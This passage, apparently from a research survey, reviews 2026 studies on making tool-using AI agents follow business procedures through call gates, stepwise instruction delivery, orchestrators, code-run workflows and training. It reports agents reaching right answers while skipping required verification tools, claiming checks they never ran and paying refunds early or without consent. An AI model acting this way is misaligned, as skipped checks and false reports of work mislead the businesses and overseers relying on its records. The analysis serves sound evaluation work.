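| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
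| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

In Elkoussy and Perez's results, blocking with a warning made Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash more compliant and more accurate. Gemma-4-26B, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant but less accurate, and the two Qwen models did worse on both measures. Only two of the seven models became more accurate, although Elkoussy and Perez write that this setting helps most models on both measures. Average accuracy still rose by about 2 points because those two gains were large.

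Blocking wrong steps produced more wrong answers in these tasks, where a call made out of order does no damage because the tools only do arithmetic and keep no records. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer even though it rarely followed the prescribed sequence. Most of the runs that the gate interrupted would have ended well, so *q* was high and blocking could do little to raise the success rate. In the airline tasks, by contrast, a forbidden cancellation spoils the result as soon as it runs.

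With warnings, all seven models passed more of the checks on the order of calls, but six passed fewer of the checks on exact arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 15% to 66% on call order and fell from 96% to 76% on arguments. Perhaps the interruptions made the models lose track of intermediate results, or used up the limited number of calls they could make. Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

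The models repeated a refused call unchanged in only about 2% of the cases that the researchers could classify. The paper counts all the other cases as ones where the model followed the warning, but they show only that its next call was different, and that call may have been wrong too. Gemma-4-26B alone accounted for about 70% of the gate's interventions, which suggests that it often went from one mistake to the next.

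Terminating the run lowered accuracy for all seven models, by 13 points on average. Of the three settings, it gave the lowest accuracy for five models and the lowest compliance for three. A terminated run has no answer, even if the agent would have corrected itself on the next attempt. Gemma-4-31B, which could fix most of its mistakes, answered correctly 91.1% of the time when it could keep trying and 50.0% when the software ended the run.

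Terminating the run might still be right when further attempts are dangerous, for example if an agent keeps trying to send money to the wrong account. But Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping midway can also cause harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, the customer is left with no flight.

### Separating guidance from enforcement

In most of these experiments, the gate changed both the information the agent had and the actions it could take. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these two effects in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for Skilder, which sells software that gives an agent tools only for the roles it has taken on, such as first-line support or billing.

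In their test, a business customer complains about an outage and wants a refund. The company's policy requires the agent to verify what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50% credit. The agent may pay a refund of up to $500 only if the customer declines both offers. Every agent could look up this policy with the same tool. In some set-ups, a gate also blocked any refund until the agent had opened the ticket and made both offers. Six models attempted the task five times in each set-up, for a total of 30 runs per set-up.

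| Set-up | Successful runs | Runs with an early refund | Runs with a refused refund | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, no gate | 20 | 9 | n/a | n/a |
| All tools, gate | 27 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Tools by role, no gate | 25 | 5 | n/a | n/a |
| Tools by role, gate | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The gate stopped every early refund in both set-ups. The number of successful runs rose by seven when the agent had all the tools from the start and fell by one when it got them by role. With only 30 runs per set-up, either change could be due to chance.

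Despite the difference, the gate probably worked no worse with role-based tools. After a refusal, agents recovered at similar rates, in eight of 12 runs with role-based tools and six of eight with the other tools. But agents with role-based tools attempted an early refund in 12 runs with the gate, while only five early refunds had gone through without it. The gate therefore put more runs at risk of failure than it had early refunds to prevent. It is unclear from the data why these agents tried more often.

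Success in this test also depends partly on compliance. A run passed only if it passed every check on its tool calls, so an early refund presumably made it fail. That would make *q* in the formula zero for those runs, the most favourable case for a gate. If the only requirement had been that the customer ended up with a refund, the agents that paid early would have passed and the gate could have lowered the score.

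Stettler and colleagues tested a simulation of their own product, so they have an interest in the results. To their credit, they report that the best success rate came from an ordinary gate with all the tools available, a setup that doesn't need their way of delivering tools.

### When gates help, do nothing or do harm

Gates seem most likely to increase success when the tools accept forbidden calls, those calls spoil the result, and the agent can find a permitted alternative after a refusal. If the tools already reject forbidden calls, a gate adds little. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of the rules. Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight of these tasks, and successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop may come from a bug that made the gates refuse some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. On 200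 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a gate that checked whether calls were well formed never blocked a call.

A gate most obviously does harm when it refuses a correct step. GPT-5.2 improved overall with gates but did worse on three airline tasks where they fired, so gates that suit one model may block too much of another's correct work. Even a correct refusal doesn't help if the agent can't recover from it. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five runs.

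A gate can also allow a smaller mistake that its rule permits. In another of Stettler and colleagues' tests, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to a human. Without a limit on refunds, agents that had all the tools paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With Skilder's limit of $500, no agent paid more than that, but in nine of 60 runs the agent paid $500 that the customer hadn't agreed to accept.

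The size of any gain depends heavily on how often customers ask for forbidden things. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they provoke violations, compared with 12.4 points on the full set. ToolGuard's gain of 23.5 points came from 22 airline tasks selected in a similar way. If ToolGuard had made no difference on the other 28, the gain over all 50 would have been about 10 points.

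The choice of model to simulate the customer can also distort the estimate. Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini played the customer, but in only 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. A gate would have looked far more useful in the first test, even though the agent and the bank were the same in both.

A firm can estimate *f* and *q* from its own traffic before it blocks anything, by having the gate log the calls it would refuse, letting them run, and checking how those runs end. AgentLTL has a setting that works this way. If most of the runs end well, the gate may still be worth having for compliance, but it will probably lower the success rate unless agents nearly always recover from being blocked. The firm can estimate *r* only by switching the gate on.

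## What is gained and lost when an agent receives one step at a time?

A gate refuses particular calls, but the agent can still read the whole procedure and choose what to try next. In a stricter method, a server gives the agent one instruction at a time and releases the next only after the agent reports that it has finished. In tests run in July and August 2026, agents given instructions this way skipped far fewer steps, but the three larger models gave fewer right answers, and every model cost more than twice as much to run.

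### How stepwise delivery works

In *One Step at a Time*, Hans Schabert and Christoph Peters put each procedure on a server that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. For the refund task, a run might go like this:

1. The agent calls a tool named run_sop, and the server returns the first instruction, which is to verify the customer's identity.
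2. The agent calls the verification tool, then reports to the server what it did and what it found.
3. The server stores this report and returns the second instruction, which is to read the order.
4. The cycle repeats until the agent has reported the last step.

An agent that receives one step at a time can't jump ahead to an instruction it hasn't seen, but it also can't prepare for one. If the last step requires the delivery date, an agent with the whole procedure could note the date while it has the order open, but an agent that has seen only the first two steps has no reason to.

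This server controls what the agent knows but, unlike a gate, doesn't limit what the agent can do. As Schabert and Peters describe it, the server moves on when the agent reports a step complete, and they don't mention checking that report against the agent's tool calls. An agent could therefore report a verification that it never ran. The server also wouldn't stop an early payment if the agent already had access to the payment tool. To guarantee that no payment is made early, a firm would still have to put a gate on payments.

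### The tasks

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 2,000 tasks from 12 business domains, such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and spotting abuse of a referral scheme. It is separate from SOPBench, which Li and colleagues built on graphs of prerequisites. Each SOP-Bench task has a written procedure, mock tools that return stored answers, and a correct final output. Its scores depend only on whether the agent finishes and whether its output is right, though Nandi and colleagues invite others to add measures of planning and tool use.

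The procedures in *SOP-Bench* may be tidier than a real company's. For the 2025 version, a language model wrote them from short descriptions and people checked them. According to the 2026 paper, experts wrote the first drafts and a model refined them. Both papers list the same length for each of the ten procedures they share, so the text probably didn't change much between versions.

Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures in a stricter style, using words such as MUST and SHOULD as internet standards define them. They also added exact tool names, decision thresholds and instructions for unusual cases. Four open models then attempted each task once with the whole rewritten procedure in the prompt and once with the same text delivered in steps, for a total of 15,475 runs in 13 domains. Newer versions of the three larger models are now available.

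### More steps completed, but fewer right answers

To count false passes, Schabert and Peters compare the tools that the agent called with the tools that the task should need:

coverage = expected tools that the agent called ÷ all expected tools

Under their definition, a run follows the procedure if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that reach this threshold and give the right answer. If an agent answers 80 of 100 tasks correctly but calls fewer than half the expected tools in ten of those 80, its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its grounded accuracy is 70%.

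The table shows the results for 12 domains, with the whole procedure first and stepwise delivery second. (Schabert and Peters left out video annotation because its many branches made the threshold unreliable.)

| Model | Runs that reached the threshold | Grounded accuracy | Change in ordinary accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 |
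| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

All four models followed the procedure more often. Only the smallest, Ministral, clearly improved in grounded accuracy, by 6.5 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from replacing right answers that had skipped the procedure with right answers that followed it. Its ordinary accuracy also rose, but that could be chance. The three larger models all lost more ordinary accuracy than chance would explain.

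The most striking false passes came from the "know your business" domain, in which a financial firm checks a company's details. Each model had 90 tasks in each condition.

| Model | Whole procedure: right answers | Of these, below the threshold | Stepwise: right answers | Of these, below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
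| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's right answers came from runs that skipped most of the checks. Schabert and Peters write that the agents reached these answers without running a single verification tool. Their published measure supports a weaker claim, because an agent that called three of eight expected tools would also fall below the threshold.

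Across the four models, stepwise delivery raised the number of grounded right answers from 147 to 175 but cut the total number of right answers from 259 to 178. This is an improvement for an auditor who would reject any answer without the checks behind it. If the firm only wants to know which companies to accept, it loses 81 right answers and pays more for the rest.

Rewriting the procedures probably caused many of these false passes. In a separate test with DeepSeek V3.2, 0.3% of right answers fell below the threshold when the prompt contained the original procedures, and 5.1% did when it contained the rewritten ones. Schabert and Peters conclude that the more explicit text let the model infer answers without calling the tools. The rewriting still helped overall, raising grounded accuracy from 60.6% to 78.4%. Delivering the rewritten text in steps barely changed grounded accuracy, which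 was 77.8%.

### Where stepwise delivery helps and where it hurts

The effect on grounded accuracy varied widely between domains. Across the four models, accuracy rose by 40 points in traffic-spoofing detection and by 13 in patient registration, but fell by 22 points in video classification and by 14 in the harder version of the referral-abuse procedure.

Most of Ministral's improvement comes from one domain, traffic spoofing, where its grounded accuracy rose from 6% to 64%. When each domain counts equally, Ministral gained about 6 points across all 12 domains, but only 1.4 across the other 11. Stepwise delivery therefore seems to help a small model with procedures it would otherwise barely follow, rather than make it slightly better at everything.

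The losses were largest in procedures with many branches. The two referral-abuse procedures have the same purpose, but one is harder. The easier one uses three tools and has three possible outcomes, and stepwise delivery lowered grounded accuracy there by 6 points. The harder one uses six tools and has 12 decision points and seven possible outcomes, and grounded accuracy fell by 14 points. Schabert and Peters attribute such losses to the agent's inability to look ahead. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by giving the agent a summary of the later steps.

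Their server also makes branching harder than it has to be, because it releases the steps in a fixed order and the agent must work out which ones apply. A more elaborate server could choose the branch. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer support agents, describes an orchestrator, a program that tracks the procedure. After each tool result, it finds the next step, replaces the agent's instructions and changes which tools the agent can use.

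Delivering the procedure in steps made runs cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and take 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. The extra cost comes mainly from resending the growing conversation to the model at every step. Storing the repeated text between calls, which Schabert and Peters didn't do, would reduce the extra cost considerably. They point out that Kimi costs about 3.5 times as much per grounded answer as Ministral when both work in steps. But a firm using Kimi would have little reason to deliver the procedure in steps if it only wanted accuracy. Kimi with the whole procedure costs about $0.025 per grounded answer, compared with $0.015 for Ministral in steps, and gives many more grounded answers.

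### Does the measure show that agents followed the procedure?

Coverage is a loose test of compliance because it ignores the order of the calls, their arguments and any extra calls. Suppose a refund procedure has four expected tools: verify the customer, read the order, record the confirmation and pay. An agent that paid first and then read the order, without verifying the customer or recording the confirmation, would count as having followed the procedure because it called two of the four tools.

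Raising the threshold changes the result for the stronger models. If a run must include every expected tool, stepwise delivery lowers compliance from 87% to 84% of runs for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. But SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task requires, so in two branching domains Schabert and Peters had to infer the list from successful runs. Stepwise delivery looks worse if the list comes from runs where the agent received the whole procedure, and better if it comes from stepwise runs. They conclude that the drop in false passes is reliable for Ministral but depends on the measure for the other three models.

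Part of the improvement follows directly from the design, because an agent that must report on each step before it can see the next is bound to go through more of them. The server doesn't guarantee that agents will carry out the steps the same way each time. DeepSeek and GLM became clearly more consistent, and on dangerous goods GLM went from six different sequences of tool calls to one. But Ministral became less consistent. On video classification, its runs followed 44 different sequences when it received the whole procedure and 85 when it received one step at a time.

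Even where the improvement is real, the experiment can't show what caused it, because stepwise delivery changed three things at once. The agent read a shorter instruction at each point, it couldn't see later steps, and it received extra advice with each step, such as an instruction to treat an empty tool result as a success. Schabert and Peters propose a test in which the agent sees one step at a time but can ask for any other step. If the results stayed the same, hiding the later steps would be unnecessary.

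The preparation may also have favored stepwise delivery. The researchers corrected mistakes in the procedures by reading records of stepwise runs, but didn't check runs in which the agent received the whole procedure at once in the same way. They also used tasks from the same set for these corrections and for the final test.

### Faithful execution of a faulty procedure

An agent that can see the whole procedure can sometimes work around a mistake in it, while an agent that receives one step at a time is more likely to carry the mistake out. This is bad for the customer but useful to whoever maintains the procedure.

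In pilot runs, the agent scored 14 points lower on customer service when it received one step at a time than when it received the whole prompt. Using the step records, the researchers found a decision whose conditions were in the wrong order. The condition for marking a case as escalated came before the condition for marking it as resolved, so the agent escalated cases that it had already resolved. A second agent, which received the records of the failed steps, corrected the order in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

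The benchmark itself also had a fault. One warehouse task requires the agent to check a package's barcode with a tool and follow a different path depending on whether it matches. The tool ignored the barcode and reported a match whenever the purchase order number was even. Its result disagreed with the benchmark's answer key in 62 of 150 tasks, so an agent that relied on the tool could score at most 58.7%.

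DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% on these tasks when it received one step at a time and 57% when it received the whole procedure. The second score was higher because the agent read the right barcode result directly from the task's input data instead of relying on the tool. Judging by outcomes alone would have favoured the agent that bypassed the procedure and given no reason to suspect the tool. Schabert and Peters excluded this domain from their main results.

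The fault may also have affected earlier scores. Nandi and colleagues report a best result of 69% on the warehouse tasks, which is above the ceiling for an agent that accepts the tool's output. Their set had 200 tasks rather than 150, so the ceiling may have been different. But if their tool had the same fault, the best agent probably scored well partly by not following the procedure.

### When the whole procedure works better

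Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* that using an orchestrator to control an agent from outside does harm when the agent is a strong model holding a conversation.

They wrote three customer-service procedures as flowcharts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow each in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained the whole flowchart and the model kept track of its own place. In the second, a program built with LangGraph, a popular library for building agents out of connected steps, added only the current step's instructions to the prompt. Where the flowchart branched, the program made an extra call to the model to choose the next step. In both versions, the model could see the earlier conversation, and another copy of Claude played the customer.

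Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure. Claude Sonnet scored each one from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy with the customer's information, consistency, handling of changes, and naturalness. The version with the whole flowchart scored higher on all five criteria in all three procedures. Its average scores ranged from 4.53 to 5.00, compared with 4.17 to 4.84 for the orchestrated version. The table lists the whole-flowchart version first and the orchestrated version second. A conversation counts as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success.

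| Procedure | Steps in the flowchart | Failures | Model calls per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% / 24% | 8.7 / 10.8 | $0.10 / $0.08 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% / 9% | 6.9 / 9.4 | $0.08 / $0.05 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% / 17% | 10.0 / 17.3 | $0.22 / $0.17 |

Giving the agent one step at a time cost less here, even though it took more calls, because the model didn't have to read the full flowchart on every call. It cost more in Schabert and Peters's system because the text grew with each step.

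Dennis and colleagues blame most of the failures on wrong choices at the branches. In one insurance conversation, the orchestrator sent the agent back to questions that the customer had already answered, and the claim never reached a settlement. Another of their examples is less convincing. In the published excerpt, the simulated customer gives a budget of €2,600 as the total for four people and later insists that it was per person. Dennis and colleagues write that the orchestrated travel agent lost track of which it was, but the agent had understood correctly the first time.

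Some of the results depend on which model judged the conversations. Claude gave every orchestration-free conversation in travel and Zoom support a perfect 5 for naturalness, although its instructions were to give a 5 only rarely. When GPT-4.1 judged the same conversations, the difference in naturalness almost disappeared. GPT-4.1 still scored the whole flowchart significantly higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including task success in all three procedures, and never scored the orchestrator significantly higher.

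### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies mostly agree that strong models give fewer right answers when they receive one step at a time. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi all lost ordinary accuracy with stepwise delivery, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with an orchestrator. Both studies also found problems with branching, and all three of Dennis and colleagues' procedures include branches. The model that gained most from stepwise delivery was small, and Dennis and colleagues tested no small models. They acknowledge that weaker models, or agents that work with databases and other tools, might still benefit from orchestration.

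The studies differ mainly in what they measured. Dennis and colleagues' agents had no external tools, so they had no tool calls to skip. The judge read the conversation and decided whether the agent seemed to move through the stages to a clear end. The published instructions to the judge don't include the flowchart, so the judge couldn't reliably tell whether the agent had taken the right branch.

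In one insurance conversation, a customer gives his name and policy number, and the agent replies that it has confirmed his details and his level of cover. The agent hadn't looked anything up, because it had no way to do so. The judge gave this conversation 5 out of 5 for task success. That may be fair in a test of conversation, but the same reply from an agent working for a real insurer would fail under the refund example's rule about evidence.

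Dennis and colleagues provide good evidence that a strong model can hold a better conversation when it can see the whole procedure, but not that it will perform every check. To test that, someone would need to run their comparison with real tool calls and score the trace.

### Hiding the steps or pointing to the right one

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Li and colleagues' SOPBench, which checks both the final database and the order of the agent's verifications. They also separated two of the changes that stepwise delivery usually combines.

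First, a program converted the benchmark's machine-readable rules into pseudo-code, a structured text halfway between English and a programming language. Each customer request became a short routine that refers to a smaller routine for each check. Each smaller routine contains the rule, the tool for verifying it and the evidence to return. If a required check fails, the agent must refuse the request under the main routine.

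The agent then worked with the benchmark's original text, the whole pseudo-code, or a system that showed only the routine in use. In the banking domain, this cut the visible instructions from about 10,000 characters to 570. When the agent started a check, the system showed that check's routine, and when the check was finished, it returned the agent to the right place in the main one. The table gives the share of 125 banking tasks that each model passed. (The researchers had dropped nine others that no earlier system had passed, at least some of them because of faults in the benchmark.)

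| Model | Original text | Whole pseudo-code | Current routine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved almost entirely on requests it should refuse. Its success rate on those rose from 69% with the original text to 93% with the pseudo-code and 100% with one routine at a time. Its success rate on requests it should carry out changed little. As in Schabert and Peters's test of an earlier DeepSeek model, rewriting the procedure helped more than changing how the agent received it.

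The last column reverses the pattern in Schabert and Peters's study, where the smallest model gained most. Here the two weakest models lost 14 and 26 points compared with the whole pseudo-code. Across seven domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 58 tasks with the current routine that it failed with the whole pseudo-code, and 19 tasks the other way round. Qwen2.5-7B, tested in six of those domains, passed 59 tasks only with the current routine and 237 only with the whole pseudo-code.

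Yu and colleagues attribute the weak models' losses to poor discipline. The models could identify their place in the procedure when asked, but didn't act on it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, often kept checking after it had completed the request. The paper also tested whether the extra calls needed to enter and leave routines caused the losses. When the same calls were required but the whole program stayed visible, neither weak model did significantly worse.

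The two studies may conflict less than they appear to from the averages. Schabert and Peters's server gave out steps in a linear sequence, yet Ministral still lost 16 points on video classification and 22 on the harder referral procedure. Small models may benefit from a simple sequence but struggle with branches and nested checks. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini also date from 2024, and training for tool use has improved since then. Nobody has yet run the same small model through both systems, which would be the simplest way to find out.

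Yu and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Schabert and Peters had proposed, putting the current routine at the top of the prompt but leaving the whole program visible below it. Across 819 tasks in seven domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 88.2% with the plain pseudo-code, 91.0% with the current routine on top and 92.9% with the rest hidden. About 60% of the gain came from pointing the agent to the current routine, and the rest from hiding everything else. For a strong model, highlighting the current step may be a good compromise, since the agent can still look ahead.

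Neither version prevents violations, because the system only controls what the agent sees. An agent that ignores the current routine can still call any tool. Yu and colleagues recommend separate gates for actions that can't be undone. Their converter also requires machine-readable rules, so a firm with an ordinary manual would have to translate it first.

### Moving the procedure into code

The last possibility is to have ordinary code run the procedure instead of the model. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that code should control the order of steps, the loops and the branches, and call the model only when a step needs judgement or writing.

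Qi and colleagues give the example of a task to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model that controls the steps might fetch the first page twice and skip the fifth. A three-line loop fetches each page exactly once and calls the model eight times for summaries. They argue that better models can't remove the problem, because even a small error rate adds up over a long task. An agent that chooses the right next step 99% of the time, with independent errors, has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

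Code can also guarantee that a required step happens, which a gate can't. For example, a program that handles the payment can send the receipt in the next line of code.

The argument about control is sound when the steps are known in advance, but Qi and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for it. They built an agent that operates a computer and tested it on three of the domains in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, it succeeded in 93.5% of browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks that involve several applications and 100% of operating-system tasks, using at most 15 steps. The best results they list from other systems, which had up to 100 steps, were 78.5%, 65.7% and 95.8%. (They also give overall scores of 86.8% and 80.4%, but these probably cover different sets of tasks, because no single weighting of the three domains reproduces all the overall scores in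 their table.)

The other results come from a public leaderboard, and those systems differ from Qi and colleagues' in many ways besides whether code controls the steps. A better test would give the same model the same tools and instructions, once with code controlling the steps and once without. Qi and colleagues also didn't measure compliance with a procedure. They accept that an agent that chooses its own steps may suit open-ended work, such as research or brainstorming, where nobody knows the steps in advance.

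Code also leaves some of the hardest judgements to the model. In the refund task, a program could verify the customer, read the order, ask for confirmation and pay, always in that sequence. But the model would still have to decide whether "I suppose so, if that's the only option" counts as a yes. If it wrongly treats that as a yes, the program will pay the refund without proper consent, and its log will show every step in the right sequence.

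## How does enforcing a procedure compare with training a model to follow it?

Training can make a model follow a procedure more often and cost much less to run, but it can't guarantee that the model will never pay before it verifies, as a gate can for rules that someone has encoded. It is unclear whether training or a gate improves an agent's success more, because no published study seems to have tried both on the same model and tasks.

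A developer can train a model to follow whatever procedure is in its prompt, or train it on one particular procedure until the prompt no longer needs to include it. This difference matters most when a rule changes.

### Imitation and reinforcement

The simpler method is imitation (supervised fine-tuning). A developer collects traces in which an agent followed the procedure, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the model is more likely to produce the same messages and tool calls.

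These traces have to follow the procedure as well as succeed. If the developer keeps every run that passes an outcome check, some will be false passes that skipped required steps, and the model will learn to skip those steps too. A model trained only on clean traces gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes.

The other method is reinforcement learning. In one common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. A model that always fails therefore learns little from a pass-or-fail score, which is one reason to give partial credit for the rules an attempt followed.

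*AgentOrch* (2026) trains models to write a whole workflow of tool calls in advance, first by imitating reference workflows and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reward measures how closely the model's workflow matches the reference in its tools, arguments and structure, without running it. This keeps training simple, but a workflow that would have worked gets a low score if it differs from the reference.

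### A reward for following the procedure

Elkoussy and Perez used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They used 300 tasks, each with a prompt that states the procedure, and the model attempted each task 16 times. The reward has three parts:

Reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness

Compliance is the AgentLTL compliance score. The answer part is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. Closeness measures how much the trace resembles a reference trace. It equals e^(−d), where *d* is the edit distance between the two. Adding a call, removing one or replacing it with a call to a different tool counts as 1, and correcting the arguments of a call counts as 0.5. A trace with one wrong argument and one unnecessary call has *d* = 1.5 and a closeness of 0.22.

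In the refund task, with the same invented rules and weights as before, the reference trace is "verify, read the order, get confirmation, pay, send the receipt". If the agent skips the confirmation but does everything else properly, its compliance score is again 0.75. The refund is right, so the answer part is 1. One call is missing, so *d* = 1 and closeness is e^(−1), or 0.37. The reward is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.72.

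| Hypothetical run | Compliance | Answer | Closeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference trace | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gets confirmation before reading the order, which the rules allow | 1.00 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Skips the confirmation | 0.75 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Verifies only after paying | 0.67 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Does nothing and gives no answer | 0.83 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

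The combined reward gives doing nothing the lowest score, which a reward for compliance alone would not, but it gives the permitted change of order almost the same score as the missing confirmation. In a business that allows several sequences, the model would therefore learn to treat one of them as the only correct one.

GRPO can also reinforce a violation for a while. If these five runs formed one group, the average reward would be 0.71, so the run without confirmation would score slightly above average and training would make it a little more likely. As the model's other attempts improved, the average would rise above that run's score, and training would then make it less likely.

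### What the small model learned

Training improved the model on every test. The table gives the results before and after.

| Test | Tasks | Right answers | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.56 → 0.85 |
| Trained patterns, some with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.62 → 0.77 |
| Patterns left out of training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
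| Trained patterns with renamed tools | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |

On the patterns left out of training, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and the compliance score by 17.5. With renamed tools, accuracy rose by the same amount and compliance by 12.5. For example, "tool_a" might become "verify_checksum" but still do the same arithmetic. The model had therefore learned more than the tools' names.

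How much more is harder to say. The only two left-out patterns were a loop that runs until a total reaches a target and a series of branching decisions. The training tasks included shorter loops and branches, so the model had practised the components. A harder test is the one benchmark pattern that has no counterpart in training and uses tools the model had never seen. Accuracy on that pattern rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Elkoussy and Perez consider this their strongest evidence of a transferable skill, but each pattern makes up only a twelfth of the benchmark, so the gain is about ten more correct answers in 30 runs.

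The model also stopped making pointless calls, and its average on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 tool calls per task to 9.1. But the harder tasks can require 20 to 50 calls, and the model had trained only on tasks of at most eight, so it may be cutting long procedures short. It got no right answers on the pattern that combines nested loops with branches, either before or after training on simpler patterns.

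The researchers trained one small model and tested it only with arithmetic tools, so these results don't show that the method works on large models or real procedures. They point out that a larger model remembers more and may be harder to train out of using shortcuts. Their main results also compare the trained model only with the untrained one. Comparing it with a model trained on right answers alone would show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the process.

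### Putting a policy into the weights

Other researchers train a model on the content of a policy, mostly to save money. A company's policy can take up most of the prompt, and the model must process it again at every step. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the policy with a short identifier and trained the model to behave as if the full text were in the prompt.

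Their baseline was imitation, using between 1,000 and 30,000 traces with written reasoning. Their full method adds an earlier stage. A language model sorts the statements in the policy into facts, rules of behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions, then writes training material to suit each type:

- For all of them, it writes paraphrases, questions and answers.
- For rules of behaviour, it writes examples of an agent acting properly.
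- For complex conditions, it invents many cases that the agent has to work through, such as calculating the baggage fee for a particular passenger.

The model trains on all this text and then on the traces. Liu and colleagues tested this method on artificial tasks in which the agent looks up records and calculates values using rules with up to three levels of nested conditions. The table gives success rates after training on 30,000 traces.

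| Model | Levels of conditions | Policy in the prompt, no training | Imitation only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

The older model could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt, and training greatly improved its results. The newer model could already use the policy and did slightly worse after training. For a capable model, then, training shortened the prompt but did not improve compliance. The full method also needed less data than imitation alone. With 1,000 traces and three levels of conditions, it reached 36% on the older model and 16% on the newer one, compared with 0% and 1% for imitation alone.

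The researchers also tested the method on τ-bench with Qwen3-32B. The success rate was 27.0% with the policy in the prompt, 23.5% after imitation alone and 28.7% after the full method, which also shortened the input by about a third. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, so the full method's lead over the prompt is probably two tasks in a single run.

This test also provides little evidence about whether the agent followed the procedure. The agent received the customer's whole request at once, with no conversation, so it had no real chance to ask for a "yes" before changing an order. It learned from 282 of its own successful runs. If the researchers used τ-bench's outcome check to select them, some were probably false passes.

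### When the rule changes

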